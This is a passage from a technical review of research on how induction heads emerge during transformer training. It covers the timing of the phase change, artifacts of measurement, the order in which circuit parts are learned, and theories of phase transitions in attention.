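All of this evidence is correlational. Olsson and colleagues suggested that the models might instead have been learning at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms together. Experiments that changed the architecture or removed heads strengthened the causal case, mainly for small models. The steady score of 0.4 nats doesn't establish the cause in large models, because a model can keep the same gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens while the mechanisms behind it change.

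Changes in the training settings could also have caused the phase change. The researchers lowered the weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at each step, at about 5 billion tokens, too late to explain the phase change in the small models. But they also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens. This overlaps with the small models' phase change, so timing alone doesn't rule out the learning rate as a cause.

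Nearly all the models were also trained on the same tokens in the same order. The phase change began at a similar token count in models whose sizes differed a thousandfold. This could partly reflect what was in the text at that point, although it looks like a regularity of learning. Olsson and colleagues retrained the small models, but not the large ones, on a collection of internet books and saw the phase change develop in the same way.

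The timing is also much less precise for the large models. The small models have 200 snapshots each, about 50 million tokens apart. The six large ones have only 14 or 15 each, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. One snapshot falls at 2.15 billion tokens, and in the four smallest of these six models the next two fall at about 4.3 and 8.6 billion. Only one snapshot falls within the window of 2.5 to 5 billion, so most of the evidence that the change was fast comes from the small models.

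### Later measurements of the timing

Snapshots of public models can also be too far apart around the onset. This was true of Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained their own copy for *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*. They used the same text in a different order and saved the model every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps.

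Their measurement tests whether two predictions depend on the same weights. From each snapshot they sampled many slightly altered versions of the model and recorded each version's loss on each token. If the losses on two tokens rise and fall together across the versions, both predictions probably depend on the same weights. The test sequences consisted of random tokens repeated once, and no two sequences had any tokens in common. A link between the repeated parts of two sequences therefore had to come from a shared way of handling repetition. This link rose suddenly, peaked and then leveled off, while links involving the unrepeated parts showed no such change. The heads' induction scores began to rise just before this link did. The result fits a general matching rule better than a collection of separately memorized pairs.

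Using the public snapshots, Lee and colleagues saw links between repeated patterns in ordinary text begin to strengthen as early as step 128. That is probably too early to be the circuit. Many of the pairs that repeat in ordinary text are common word pairs, which a model can learn to predict without looking back.

Larger models appear to follow a similar schedule. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined three public models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. (OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token.) Xu tested them on 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which A B appeared once and A appeared again at the end. A head counted as an induction head if its attention to the correct position was at least 50 times its typical attention to other positions. Pythia had at least three such heads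 at about 6 billion training tokens, OLMo at 23 billion and OLMoE at 20 billion. Pythia was trained on a text collection called the Pile, while Xu lists the other two as trained on another collection, DCLM.

These figures are upper limits on when the circuit appeared. The head that ended up strongest in Pythia had a ratio of 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at 6.3 billion, with no snapshot in between in the main series. But a separate test in the same paper used a snapshot from step 1,000, about 2.1 billion tokens, and some head there already had a ratio of 125. OLMo had two of its three final induction heads by 10 billion tokens. OLMoE's first public snapshot is at 20 billion, so its circuit could have formed at any time before that.

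| Models | Snapshots near the onset (billions of tokens) | Induction heads appear |
|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues, small models | every 0.05 | about 1 to 3 billion |
| Olsson and colleagues, large models | 2.15, 4.3, 8.6 (in four of the six) | about 2.5 to 5 billion |
| Xu, Pythia 1B | 1.1, 2.1, 6.3 | probably 1.1 to 2.1 billion |
| Xu, OLMo 1B | 2, 10, 23 | two of the final three by 10 billion |
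| Xu, OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 (the first) | by 20 billion |

The gap between 6 billion and 20 billion is therefore poor evidence that the two collections of text differ. Pythia's agreement with the earlier small models is more informative because Pythia was trained on different text. This agreement makes it less likely that the onset came from something peculiar to the tokens Olsson and colleagues used.

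Xu's comparison with attention sinks is better supported. A sink is a head that puts most of its attention on the first token regardless of the text. Half of all heads had become sinks by 264 billion tokens in OLMo and by 419 billion in OLMoE, which Xu describes as 10 to 20 times later than the induction heads. The share was still below half at the preceding snapshots, at 117 and 104 billion tokens, so even if it reached half immediately afterward, it did so about five times later than the induction heads appeared. An induction head often attends to the first token when it finds no match, but the circuit evidently doesn't need sinks to be widespread in the network.

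Xu also found that which heads carried out induction changed after the onset. The first and final sets of induction heads shared only about a third of their combined members. In Pythia, removing the heads that later dropped out lowered accuracy on the induction test by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit had just formed, but had no effect by the end of training, when those heads had become sinks. In OLMoE, one head's induction ratio fell from 156 to 1, yet removing it at the end of training still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. It had switched to attending to earlier copies of the current token, as the first head does in the alternative circuit seen in GPT-2. These changes are a kind of reorganization, but they happened after the ability appeared, so they can't explain the onset.

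### Could the jump come from the way researchers measure it?

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly only because of how they are scored, as Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Suppose a model gets credit only for ten correct tokens in a row. If its chance of getting each token right climbs steadily from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting all ten right rises from 0.1% to 35%, but is still only 3% when the chance per token is 70%. The score seems to take off late even though the model has been improving all along. Their argument concerned models of increasing size, but the same thing could happen during training.

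This objection does not apply to the phase change, because the change is visible in the loss. Any increase in the probability of the right token lowers the loss, so it is the kind of continuous measure that the critics recommend. The in-context learning score is the difference between two losses, so it is also continuous.

The objection applies more strongly to counts of heads that pass a threshold. In OLMo, the share of heads that Xu classed as sinks rose from 7.4% to 70.3% between neighboring snapshots, which Xu calls a sharp phase transition. A head counted as a sink once its ratio reached 30, so many heads could have risen slowly together and passed 30 at about the same time. The two snapshots are also 147 billion tokens apart, nearly 60 times the length of the induction window in Olsson and colleagues' models. In Pythia, where Xu describes a gradual ramp, the share rose from 10.9% at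 about 6 billion tokens to 46.1% at about 80 billion. That is 0.48 percentage points per billion tokens, slightly faster than the average of 0.43 during OLMo's jump. OLMo's sinks may have formed much faster for part of that interval, but the snapshots are too far apart to show whether they did.

A logarithmic time axis can also make progress look sudden. It gives every doubling of training the same width, so a curve's slope is its ordinary slope multiplied by the time elapsed. Suppose a score rises at a constant rate and reaches its maximum at 10 billion tokens, on an axis that runs from 10 million to 10 billion. Two thirds of the way along the axis, at 1 billion tokens, the score has reached only 10% of its maximum. The other 90% of the rise falls in the last third, so steady progress looks like a plateau followed by a jump. Olsson and colleagues used logarithmic axes for most plots of their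 large models. They used ordinary axes for the small models, and the bump is visible there too.

Ordinary axes can also mislead, because the same change looks more abrupt if training continues for longer afterward. A window of 2.5 billion tokens is a quarter of the small models' 10-billion-token training, but less than 1% of the 300 billion tokens used to train Pythia 1B. It is fairer to compare the speed of improvement during the window with the speed just before it. The small models pass that test, because their loss began to fall faster.

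### Were the previous-token heads already there?

Olsson and colleagues' published curves track the match step and the in-context learning score through training, but not attention to the previous token. The best observational evidence for the order in which the circuit's parts form comes from a much smaller model. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer attention-only model with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile.

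Hoogland and colleagues divided the model's training into stages using the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. It is defined using the set of nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the current loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. With two weights and a loss of w1² + w2², the set is a disk whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w1² alone, the second weight can take any value, so the set is a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, and λ = ½. A lower coefficient means that more changes to the weights leave the loss nearly unchanged, and in that sense the solution is simpler. The researchers estimated λ throughout training and drew a boundary wherever it briefly stopped changing.

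This divided training into five stages. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, and then common sequences of several tokens (n-grams). Previous-token heads formed in the third stage. Induction heads formed in the fourth, when in-context learning improved, and the model settled in the fifth. Training runs that started from other random weights went through similar stages.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) studied individual heads in the same kind of model by replacing one head's output with its average and finding the tokens whose loss rose most. At step 8,500, around the end of the third stage, the two heads that finished training as previous-token heads and the two future induction heads were all helping to predict simple n-grams.

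This pattern in the previous-token heads is what we would expect if the parts of the circuit were learned separately. The future induction heads fit reorganization better, because they had one function and later developed another, though that doesn't show that the first function delayed the second.

Two other measurements suggest that the model was losing something as well as adding parts. The local learning coefficient fell during the third stage, while the previous-token heads were forming, although adding a component alone would be expected to raise it. Wang and colleagues also measured how much each head encoded of what a one-layer model could predict. Relative to the head's overall coefficient, this amount began to decline around the same stage, with especially large declines in the future previous-token and induction heads. However, the coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum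 of the loss, and a model in the middle of training is rarely at one. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the values.

The researchers also note that these stages can be hard to see in the training loss, so a bump in the loss is not a reliable sign of the circuit in every model. Even the in-context learning score can hide part of what happens. One of the two induction heads formed several thousand steps before the other, which came to specialize partly in computer code. To confirm this, the researchers removed each head in turn and tracked the in-context learning that the other supported.

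The previous-token heads were already in place when the second induction head formed, so a lack of records probably didn't delay it. Its own match and output-copy steps still had to develop, and the first induction head had already removed some of the error that could have trained them, as the earlier solution did in the product model.

There is also a hint of earlier activity in a larger model, Pythia 1B. Xu estimated how many independent directions each head's output used across the test sequences. For the head that eventually became the strongest induction head, the number rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens. At that point, the head's attention to the correct position was only a fifth of its attention to a typical other position. The number then fell to 13 at 1.1 billion tokens and reached 48 at 6.3 billion, when the head was already doing induction. Its output therefore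 varied with the text well before it was part of the circuit, and the dip may reflect a change in what the head did. But the number of directions isn't enough to determine what the head did earlier, or whether the model's predictions depended on it.

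## Which part is learned first

In the usual account, a previous-token head develops first, followed by the match step that uses its output. The small language model that Hoogland and colleagues tracked fits this account. In tasks that consist only of copying, however, theory and experiments mostly give the opposite order, in which the output-copy step improves first and previous-token attention starts last.

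### Nineteen numbers, of which three matter

The most complete derivation is in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, by Tiberiu Muşat and colleagues at ETH Zürich. Their model reads N pairs, each an item followed by its label, then sees one of the items again and has to output its label. For "cat 7, dog 2, owl 5, dog", the correct output is 2. The pairings change with every sequence, so memorizing them doesn't help.

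They first trained an ordinary two-layer attention-only transformer, with one head in each layer, on eight such pairs. The trained weights had a simple structure and formed an induction circuit.

This led them to a simplified model with one merged matrix for queries and keys in each layer and no value matrices. It stores each layer's output in a separate part of the vector instead of adding it to what is there. Items and labels are random vectors. Each item also has a random position vector, and its label has the same position vector with the two halves swapped. This lets the first layer learn to connect a label with the item just before it, and so become a previous-token head. The loss is the squared distance between the model's output and the correct label's vector.

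With vectors of D numbers, this model has 28D² weights, or 28,672 for D = 32. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can move them in only 19 directions, whatever the values of D and N. The proof uses symmetry. Random vectors have no preferred direction, so rotating every item and label in the same way leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. Rotating the data also rotates the average gradient, but the average gradient depends on the data only through this distribution, so every rotation must leave it unchanged. The only square matrices with this property are multiples of the identity matrix, which scale all vectors equally, so one number describes each block of weights that connects items and labels. A similar argument allows two numbers for a block that connects positions, and none for a block that mixes positions with items or labels. The total is 3 numbers in the first layer,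 12 in the second and 4 in the output. Weights that start at zero have this structure, and each step of training on the average gradient preserves it.

In the researchers' experiments, only three of the 19 numbers became large, and these correspond to the three parts of the circuit. When the researchers held the other 16 at zero and trained only these three, the loss fell in almost the same way, slightly sooner. The circuit evidently didn't need the other 16. Training also had little to undo in them, since otherwise holding them at zero would have made the loss fall much sooner. This counts against reorganization, though this task gives a network few other things to learn.

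### What each part can learn from

Let c be the strength of the output-copy step, m the strength of the match step and p the strength of previous-token attention. All three start at zero, so every attention score is equal and each position attends equally to all the tokens before it. This uniform attention carries some information.

While both attention layers are still untrained, the second layer's output at the final item is the average of the 2N tokens in the pairs. The correct label makes up 1/(2N) of that average, so passing on the average is slightly better than outputting nothing. The output-copy step can therefore start learning at this stage.

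The match step has a weaker signal, which comes from the untrained first layer. Take the third pair, whose item is the fifth token in the sequence. At the label after it, the first layer averages the five preceding tokens, so the item makes up a fifth of the average. Later positions average more tokens and so contain weaker traces of the item. The second layer can therefore begin matching each item to its label before any previous-token head exists. In a long sequence, however, the trace is faint, and using it changes the output only slightly.

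Previous-token attention has to be learned last. Strengthening it makes the trace of the previous token clearer, but that helps only if the match step reads the trace and the output-copy step passes on what the match step finds.

While the second layer's attention is still nearly uniform, the equations that Muşat and colleagues derived simplify to

dc/dt ≈ (1 − c) / N

dm/dt ≈ c × A / N

dp/dt = m × (1 − A) × dm/dt

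Here A is the share of the correct label's attention that goes to its own item. It starts at 1/(2N − 1) because uniform attention includes the item. If A started at zero, m and p would never change. Unlike the parts in the product model, c can move away from zero by itself. This allows m to grow, which then allows p to grow.

The main theorem says that a part has emerged when its strength first reaches ½. For large N, the output-copy step emerges first, after a time proportional to N. The match step comes next and previous-token attention last, both after times proportional to N². Doubling the number of pairs roughly doubles the first time and quadruples the other two. The theorem relies on several assumptions:

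- Only c, m and p can change, and they start at exactly zero.
- Training follows the average gradient in infinitely small steps. With the Adam optimizer, the waits would probably be shorter and might not grow as N².
- All items, labels and position vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, which requires D to be at least 2N.
- Each layer has a single matrix in place of separate query and key matrices. With two, the match step would itself be a product of parts that start small.
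- The final item always repeats the item of the last pair. The model can't exploit this by attending to a fixed place, because the position vectors are random. But it does mean that no label except the correct one has any trace of the item.
- No position can attend to itself. This is unusual in a transformer and serves to simplify the proof.

### Emergence before the loss falls

A strength of ½ is a convenient threshold for a proof, but it isn't enough for the circuit to work. The table gives an approximate numerical solution of the full equations for N = 16.

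| Time | c (output copy) | m (match) | p (previous token) | Label's attention to its item | Final item's attention to the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3% | 3% | 1.00 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 3% | 3% | 0.98 |
| 260 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 4% | 3% | 0.97 |
| 450 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 5% | 3% | 0.97 |
| 604 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 17% | 4% | 0.94 |
| 627 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 59% | 18% | 0.5 |
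| 630 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 77% | 42% | 0.07 |

The induction head has emerged at time 450 by the theorem's definition, but the loss has hardly moved by then, and the label puts only 5% of its attention on its item. The loss halves about 180 units later. The theorem therefore describes the order in which the parts start to grow on the plateau, not when each becomes good enough to use.

The order also depends on the choice of threshold. The match strength is larger than the previous-token strength until both reach about 2.25, and is smaller after that. With a threshold of 3 instead of ½, previous-token attention would come before the match step. Attention weights, which researchers usually measure in real models, give the same reversed order. The label attends mostly to its item before the final item attends mostly to the correct label, because a good match depends on how well the label has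 recorded its item. Someone looking only at attention patterns could conclude that the previous-token head formed first, even though its weights were the last to start growing.

### Freezing one part at a time

Bietti and colleagues tested the order by preventing parts of a network from learning. They used their character sequences, in which each trigger character has a fixed successor within a sequence, and counted only the predictions that a model can get right by looking back. Their simplified two-layer model had three trainable matrices, one for each part of the circuit. In different runs, they froze one or two of the matrices for the first 300 steps, then measured how many of the right associations each matrix had stored.

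The two attention matrices began to learn only after the output matrix had learned. The output matrix learned the right associations even when both attention layers stayed at their random starting values, although the model's predictions remained poor. It could do this for much the same reason as in the item-label task. When a trigger returns, its successor must already be somewhere in the sequence, while other characters are no more common than usual, so an average over the whole sequence slightly favors the right answer.

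The match step was also easier to learn with the previous-token matrix frozen than the other way round, but training both together worked better than training them one after the other. Bietti and colleagues suggest feedback between layers may be the reason. When the experiment held one part back, the others failed to develop, which is better evidence of dependence than watching the parts appear in order. The experiment also used ordinary small batches of data and a cross-entropy loss, so the top-down order isn't peculiar to Muşat's idealized equations.

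Bietti and colleagues also proved, in a simplified setting, that three large gradient steps can build the circuit: first on the output matrix, then on the match matrix and then on the previous-token matrix. The proof shows that each step leaves enough signal for the next, but it fixes the order in advance, so it can't show that ordinary training would follow the same order.

The signal for the previous-token matrix is uneven, however. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, restate the result as a formula for how strongly position t learns to attend to position t − 1. The strength is proportional to

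(1/t) × (1 − 1/t) × (probability that the first trigger is at position t − 1)

Even if the first trigger were equally likely to appear at any position, the link at position 100 would be about a ninth as strong as the one at position 10. This is again because uniform attention mixes the previous token with more tokens as the text gets longer. In the freezing experiments, the model did learn to attend to the previous token much faster in the first 64 positions than in later ones. Wang and Sato show that this weakness disappears if the model represents positions by their distance from the current token. The model then has only one association to learn, "one step back", and examples from every position contribute to it.

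### An easier prediction that prepares the output

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) found a similar order in a task with a fixed set of 32 labels. A two-layer attention-only network read eight items with their labels, followed by a target item. A small classifier on top of the network then chose the target's label from the 32.

Accuracy on new kinds of items first rose slowly and then jumped. During the slow phase, the network learned to choose one of the eight labels in the sequence more or less at random, which raises the chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. The first layer's attention was still uniform. At the jump, labels began to attend to the items before them, and the target began to attend to the correct label. The timing was very similar in six training runs.

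Reddy then replaced the attention layers with a few adjustable numbers. The first controlled how strongly tokens attended to the previous token, the second controlled the strength of the match, and the third let the target attend to labels in general. The jump remained when Reddy fixed the third at zero, so learning to attend to labels in general did not trigger it.

An even simpler model explains why the output comes first. Using the same letters as before, with N labels in the sequence and L possible labels, the loss is

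loss = log(1 + (N − 1) e^(−z) + (L − N) e^(−z′))

z = c × (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N)

z′ = c × e^y / (e^y + 2N)

y = m × e^p / (e^p + N)

z is the correct label's lead over the other labels in the sequence, and z′ is its lead over absent labels. With untrained attention, y is zero, so z is zero and the network can't tell the labels in the sequence apart. But z′ becomes positive as soon as c does, which lets the output rule out absent labels. With N = 8 and L = 32, this can lower the loss from log 32, about 3.5, to log 8, about 2.1. Growth in c also provides a training signal for m, and growth in m does the same for p. Reddy calls these expressions nested logits, because the result of one softmax goes into the score for the next. In simulations, c rose gradually until the loss began to fall sharply, and then m and p grew quickly.

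In this model too, the factor e^p / (e^p + N) is above zero even when p is zero. It is then 1/(N + 1), or 1/9 for eight pairs. The match step can therefore start to form without a trained previous-token head, as it does in the derivation by Muşat and colleagues.

Reddy tested whether the slow phase was necessary by using only eight possible labels and including all of them in every sequence. This removed the easy improvement, because choosing a label from the sequence at random was no better than guessing. Only two of six networks learned the circuit, and the other four settled slowly into a worse solution. In the simplified model, the starting point becomes a saddle when L = N, and small differences determine which way training goes.

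The output part therefore improves independently, as a separately learned part would, but the other two parts depend on that improvement. Choosing a label at random is an earlier solution that helps the circuit, because both use the same output weights.

How long this phase lasts in a language model may depend on the architecture. Reddy points out that many models use the same vectors to represent tokens at the input and the output, which could give the output-copy step a head start and make the slow phase unnecessary.

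### When the previous-token head can go first

The opposite order is possible if something else provides the signal. *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) studies sequences in which each token depends on one earlier token. In the simplest case, this is the token just before it, and the probabilities relating the two change from one sequence to the next. To predict what follows the last token, the model has to find that token's earlier occurrences and average what came after them, which is what an induction circuit does when there are several matches.

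In their proof, the previous-token head is learned first because the procedure trains the first attention layer before the second. The output step is correct from the start, and the match step starts at a small positive strength, m₀. The gradient for the first layer is proportional to m₀, so even though that layer is trained first, the previous-token head would learn nothing in this setup if m₀ were 0.

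The proof also shows why the first layer learns to attend to the previous token rather than an earlier one. The gradient for attending from one position to another grows with the amount of information the token at one position carries about the token at the other. Information about a token can only be lost as it passes through the tokens in between, so the previous token carries the most and its attention score grows fastest. Nichani and colleagues also got the same finished circuit when they trained all the weights together from zero. The stages therefore serve to simplify the proof, and their order isn't a prediction about ordinary training.

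In natural text, a previous-token head can be useful without even a weak match step, because the information it records about the previous token helps predict short word sequences such as "in front of". The previous-token heads that Hoogland and colleagues identified helped predict such sequences before the induction heads formed.

Pure copying tasks offer no such benefit. In an item-label task, knowing which item came before a label helps only if a later layer looks that item up. The Shakespeare-based sequences of Bietti and colleagues are similar, because the next character depends only on the current one, except after triggers. The orders therefore differ because a part can begin early only if it improves some prediction without the parts that are still missing.

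| Task | Early use for previous-token records | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Item-label pairs with random vectors | None | Output copy, match, previous token |
| Characters with triggers | None | Output copy, match, previous token |
| Item-label pairs with 32 fixed labels | None | Output copy, then both kinds of attention |
| Markov chains, trained in stages | A weak match step, present from the start | Previous token, then match, by design |
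| Ordinary text | Short word sequences | Previous token, then induction heads |

### Both heads at once

In a more recent copying task, neither head visibly forms before the other. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) give a transformer a series of independent random vectors, then a query that is correlated with just one of them. The model has to predict a transformed version of the vector that came right after the matching one. There are no pairs to memorize, and no vector helps predict the next, so a previous-token head has no use outside the circuit.

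In a two-layer model with the Llama 3 architecture, the previous-token and induction scores both stayed near chance while the loss was flat, then rose sharply together to almost 1 as the loss dropped. Gonon and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and Llama 3 architectures of 2 to 32 layers and with up to 1,024 vectors in the context. Poor settings could delay the drop, make it less sharp or prevent the model from learning the task. But whenever a model learned the task, both scores rose as the loss dropped.

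This result is consistent with a top-down order. The scores measure only attention. In the numerical example for N = 16, attention also stays almost uniform for about 600 units of time while the strengths behind it grow. Both attention patterns then change within about 30 units, so they would seem to appear together on a plot of the whole run. The benchmark also has no separate score for the output-copy step, so that step could have been improving unnoticed during the plateau.

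### What the order says about the two forms of completion

A fixed order alone is weak evidence that the later parts depend on the earlier ones, because parts learned separately could also appear in the same order every time if some take longer to learn. The derived gradients and the freezing experiments give stronger evidence. They show that the later parts in these copying tasks can't be learned until the earlier ones have improved.

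In the equations of Muşat and colleagues, the parts also speed up each other's growth. A stronger match step makes previous-token attention grow faster, which makes the records clearer, which makes the match step grow faster. Without this loop, if each part waited for the one before and then grew at its own steady pace, the result would be a series of delays followed by gradual improvement, not a sudden onset. In the numerical example, the match strength takes about 450 units to grow from 0 to 1 but only 26 to grow from 2 to 4, as expected when the parts depend on each other.

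Language models probably combine the two forms, since their output-copy steps and previous-token heads have other uses and can develop early. The usual account, in which the previous-token head forms before the match step, is therefore reasonable for natural text, but this early development makes the sudden onset harder to explain. Either the circuit cannot yet use the parts that formed early, or the match step can appear suddenly even when the other parts are ready.

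## Whether a single part can appear suddenly on its own

In theory, a single part can appear suddenly on its own. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which a previous-token head appears abruptly with no other part of the induction circuit present. Accounts of conjunctive completion usually assume instead that each part improves smoothly and only the combination jumps. In the clamping experiments of Singh and colleagues, parts left to learn alone did improve smoothly.

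The network has one attention layer with a single head. Each training example is a random sequence of 25 tokens from a vocabulary of five. At every position, the network has to output the token just before it, except at the first position, where it has to output the last token of the sequence. The head that does this, called a copy head in the paper, is the same as a previous-token head.

### A landscape of attention patterns

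The theory concerns which attention pattern is most probable given P training examples, whether or not training finds it. Before any data, the weights are random, and small weights are more probable than large ones. Each setting of the weights then becomes more or less probable depending on how well it reproduces the examples. The posterior probability of an attention pattern is the total probability of all the settings that produce it. The negative logarithm of this probability can be treated as height in a landscape, where the most probable pattern is the lowest point.

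An attention pattern for 25 tokens has 625 entries, but two numbers are enough to describe the landscape because the task treats all positions alike except the previous one. One number measures how strongly the head attends to all positions equally, and the other how strongly it attends one step back. Physicists call numbers like these, which capture the overall state of a system with many components, order parameters.

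With softmax attention, the weights must add up to 1, which leaves only one free number. A convenient choice is the share a of attention that goes to the previous token. If that token's score exceeds the others by s, then

a = e^s / (e^s + 24)

With the settings of the experiments, and with two remaining scale constants set to 1 (which reproduces the paper's thresholds for linear attention), the height is approximately

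height = s² − (0.8P / 30) × R, where R = a² / (a² + (1 − a)²/24 + 6/P)

The term s² is a penalty, because high scores need large weights. R runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the output weights can recover the previous token from what the head delivers. R matters more as the number of examples grows.

| Share of attention on the previous token | Height, 250 examples | Height, 285 examples | Height, 320 examples |
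|---|---|---|---|
| 4% (uniform attention) | −0.17 | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| 6% | −0.19 | −0.26 | −0.33 |
| 11% | 0.02 | −0.21 | −0.44 |
| 19% | 0.22 | −0.26 | −0.75 |
| 24% | 0.44 | −0.18 | −0.80 |

At 250 examples, the lowest point is close to uniform attention. At 285, there are two equally deep valleys, at about 6% and 19% attention to the previous token, with a ridge between them. At 320, only the valley with more attention to the previous token is left. The ridge exists because a slightly larger share of attention helps little while the other 24 tokens still outweigh the right one, but the penalty for raising the score starts immediately.

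As P passes 285, the most probable share therefore jumps from 6% to 19% without taking any value in between. Lavie and colleagues put the jump at about 300 examples. The head is still far from fully formed at that point, and by the same formula its share then rises smoothly to about 36% at 800 examples.

### First-order, second-order and crossover

The softmax result is a first-order transition. The order parameter jumps because the lowest point moves from one valley to another, which can happen while the old valley still exists. In the formula above, both valleys exist between roughly 275 and 300 examples.

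A transition in this sense is strictly sharp only in an infinitely large system. Here the probability of a pattern is proportional to exp(−375 × height), so if two patterns differ in height by 0.02, the lower one is about 1,800 times as probable. The factor of 375 grows with sequence length, so longer sequences make the jump sharper.

Linear attention skips the softmax and uses the scores themselves, divided by 25, as attention weights. The weights no longer have to add up to 1, so the head can attend to nothing at all, and with very few examples that is the most probable pattern. At about 23 examples, uniform attention starts to grow from zero. This is a second-order transition, in which the order parameter changes continuously but with a kink at the start. A simple landscape with this behavior is

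height = (r/2) m² + (u/4) m⁴, with u above zero

While r is positive, the lowest point is at m = 0. Once r becomes negative, the lowest points are at m = ±√(−r/u), so the size of m is 0.1 when r = −0.01u and 0.2 when r = −0.04u. It grows continuously from 0, but infinitely steeply at first. The two signs are equally good because the output weights can flip sign to compensate.

In the theory, linear attention starts to favor the previous token much later, at about 322 examples. Uniform attention then declines as previous-token attention grows. This change is a crossover, which can be rapid but stays smooth even in an infinitely large system. It isn't another transition because the network had already settled on a sign when uniform attention appeared.

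Lavie and colleagues conclude that a first-order transition happens without warning, whereas fluctuations grow before a second-order one. Before the softmax jump, the share of attention on the previous token rises only from 4% to 6%, so there is little warning.

### How well trained networks fit the theory

To check the theory, Lavie and colleagues trained ten networks with the Adam optimizer at each of 14 training-set sizes, from 1 to 800 examples. They then continued each run with Langevin sampling, which adds random noise and weight decay to the gradient steps. Given enough time, this method samples weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability.

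Both methods closely matched the predicted order parameters. With softmax attention, every Adam run reached the predicted solution. With linear attention, some runs got stuck in a worse one, and the researchers excluded these from the Adam results based on their loss, not their agreement with the theory. The predicted thresholds also held when the researchers varied sequence length and vocabulary size.

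The sampling is a weaker check than it looks, because it started from the solutions that Adam had found. If the noise was too small to carry a network over the barrier between solutions, the sampler would have stayed near the one Adam had found. The training-set sizes nearest the jump were 250, 275 and 300, and the next was 400. The experiments therefore confirm a large change over a fairly narrow range, but the claim that the change is discontinuous depends on the theory.

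### Softmax attention does not always jump

Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, also varied the amount of data in a one-layer softmax model but found second-order transitions. Their network has to retrieve the one relevant token from a sequence of noise. In one version, this token carries a signal with two components, one constant and one whose sign varies between sequences. With little data, both heads use only the constant component. Above a critical amount of data, the heads gradually separate, and each adapts to one sign of the varying component.

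The type of transition therefore depends on the task as well as on the softmax. In the retrieval task, the old state becomes unstable and the new one grows out of it, whereas in the previous-token task, a separate valley becomes deeper than the old one.

Catteau and colleagues also found that two heads can come to differ by fitting noise in the training examples, without getting better at the task. So a head that diverges from its neighbors hasn't necessarily taken on a useful role.

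### From the amount of data to training time

The jump that Lavie and colleagues found occurs as the amount of training data increases. Each point on their curves is a separate network trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. The sudden onset of induction heads, by contrast, happens within a single training run. A language model trains mostly on new text, so the amount of data it has trained on grows during the run. But a network partway through a long run isn't the same as one that has finished training on less data.

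Catteau and colleagues worked out one case in which the two correspond. With strong regularization and very small starting weights, how sharply the loss curves downward from the starting point determines both how much data the first head needs to specialize and how long specialization takes. The argument depends on the starting point being unstable, so it doesn't cover a jump between two valleys in the loss.

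They also trained small versions of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 sequences. Heads that attend to grammatically related words appeared sharply as the set grew, and only when it was large enough. With large sets, these heads also appeared abruptly during training, while models trained on small sets began to overfit early. This supports a link between the sharp change with more data and the abrupt change during training in a more realistic network, though for a different kind of head. Catteau and colleagues add that other sudden changes may come purely from the dynamics of training.

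Knowing how long a part takes to emerge doesn't show what kind of change it is, because a crossover can have equally exact timescales. Lavie and colleagues make this point about *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, where emergence times grow as N and N². They describe that paper's model as a linear transformer, but its attention uses softmax, a difference that matters in their own results. The same caution applies to other formulas for plateau length. In the product model of mutually dependent parts, for example, every curve is smooth, even if it looks abrupt on a plot of the whole run.

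### One attention layer, learning over time

A single attention layer can also produce a sudden drop in loss during training. *The emergence of sparse attention* (Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified layer that reads T random vectors and must output a fixed transformation of the last one. The layer learns only an attention score for each position and an output matrix. Its loss stays nearly flat and then falls sharply. The output matrix begins to learn first, and then improvements in the attention scores and the output matrix reinforce each other.

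A seemingly single part may therefore consist of two parts that depend on each other. The layer that Lavie and colleagues studied also has to learn both an attention pattern and output weights. The sudden appearance of a previous-token head could then be a small case of conjunction rather than an exception to it.

The equations of Zucchet and colleagues make it possible to separate the two. If the output matrix is correct from the start, the only thing left to learn is the share α of attention on the right vector, which follows

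dα/dt ≈ α² (1 − α)³

One factor of α appears because a small softmax weight changes in proportion to its own size. The other appears because the learning signal for the score is also proportional to α. A very small share therefore grows very slowly.

| Number of vectors | Starting share | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4% | 17 | 34 |
| 512 | 0.2% | 513 | 531 |

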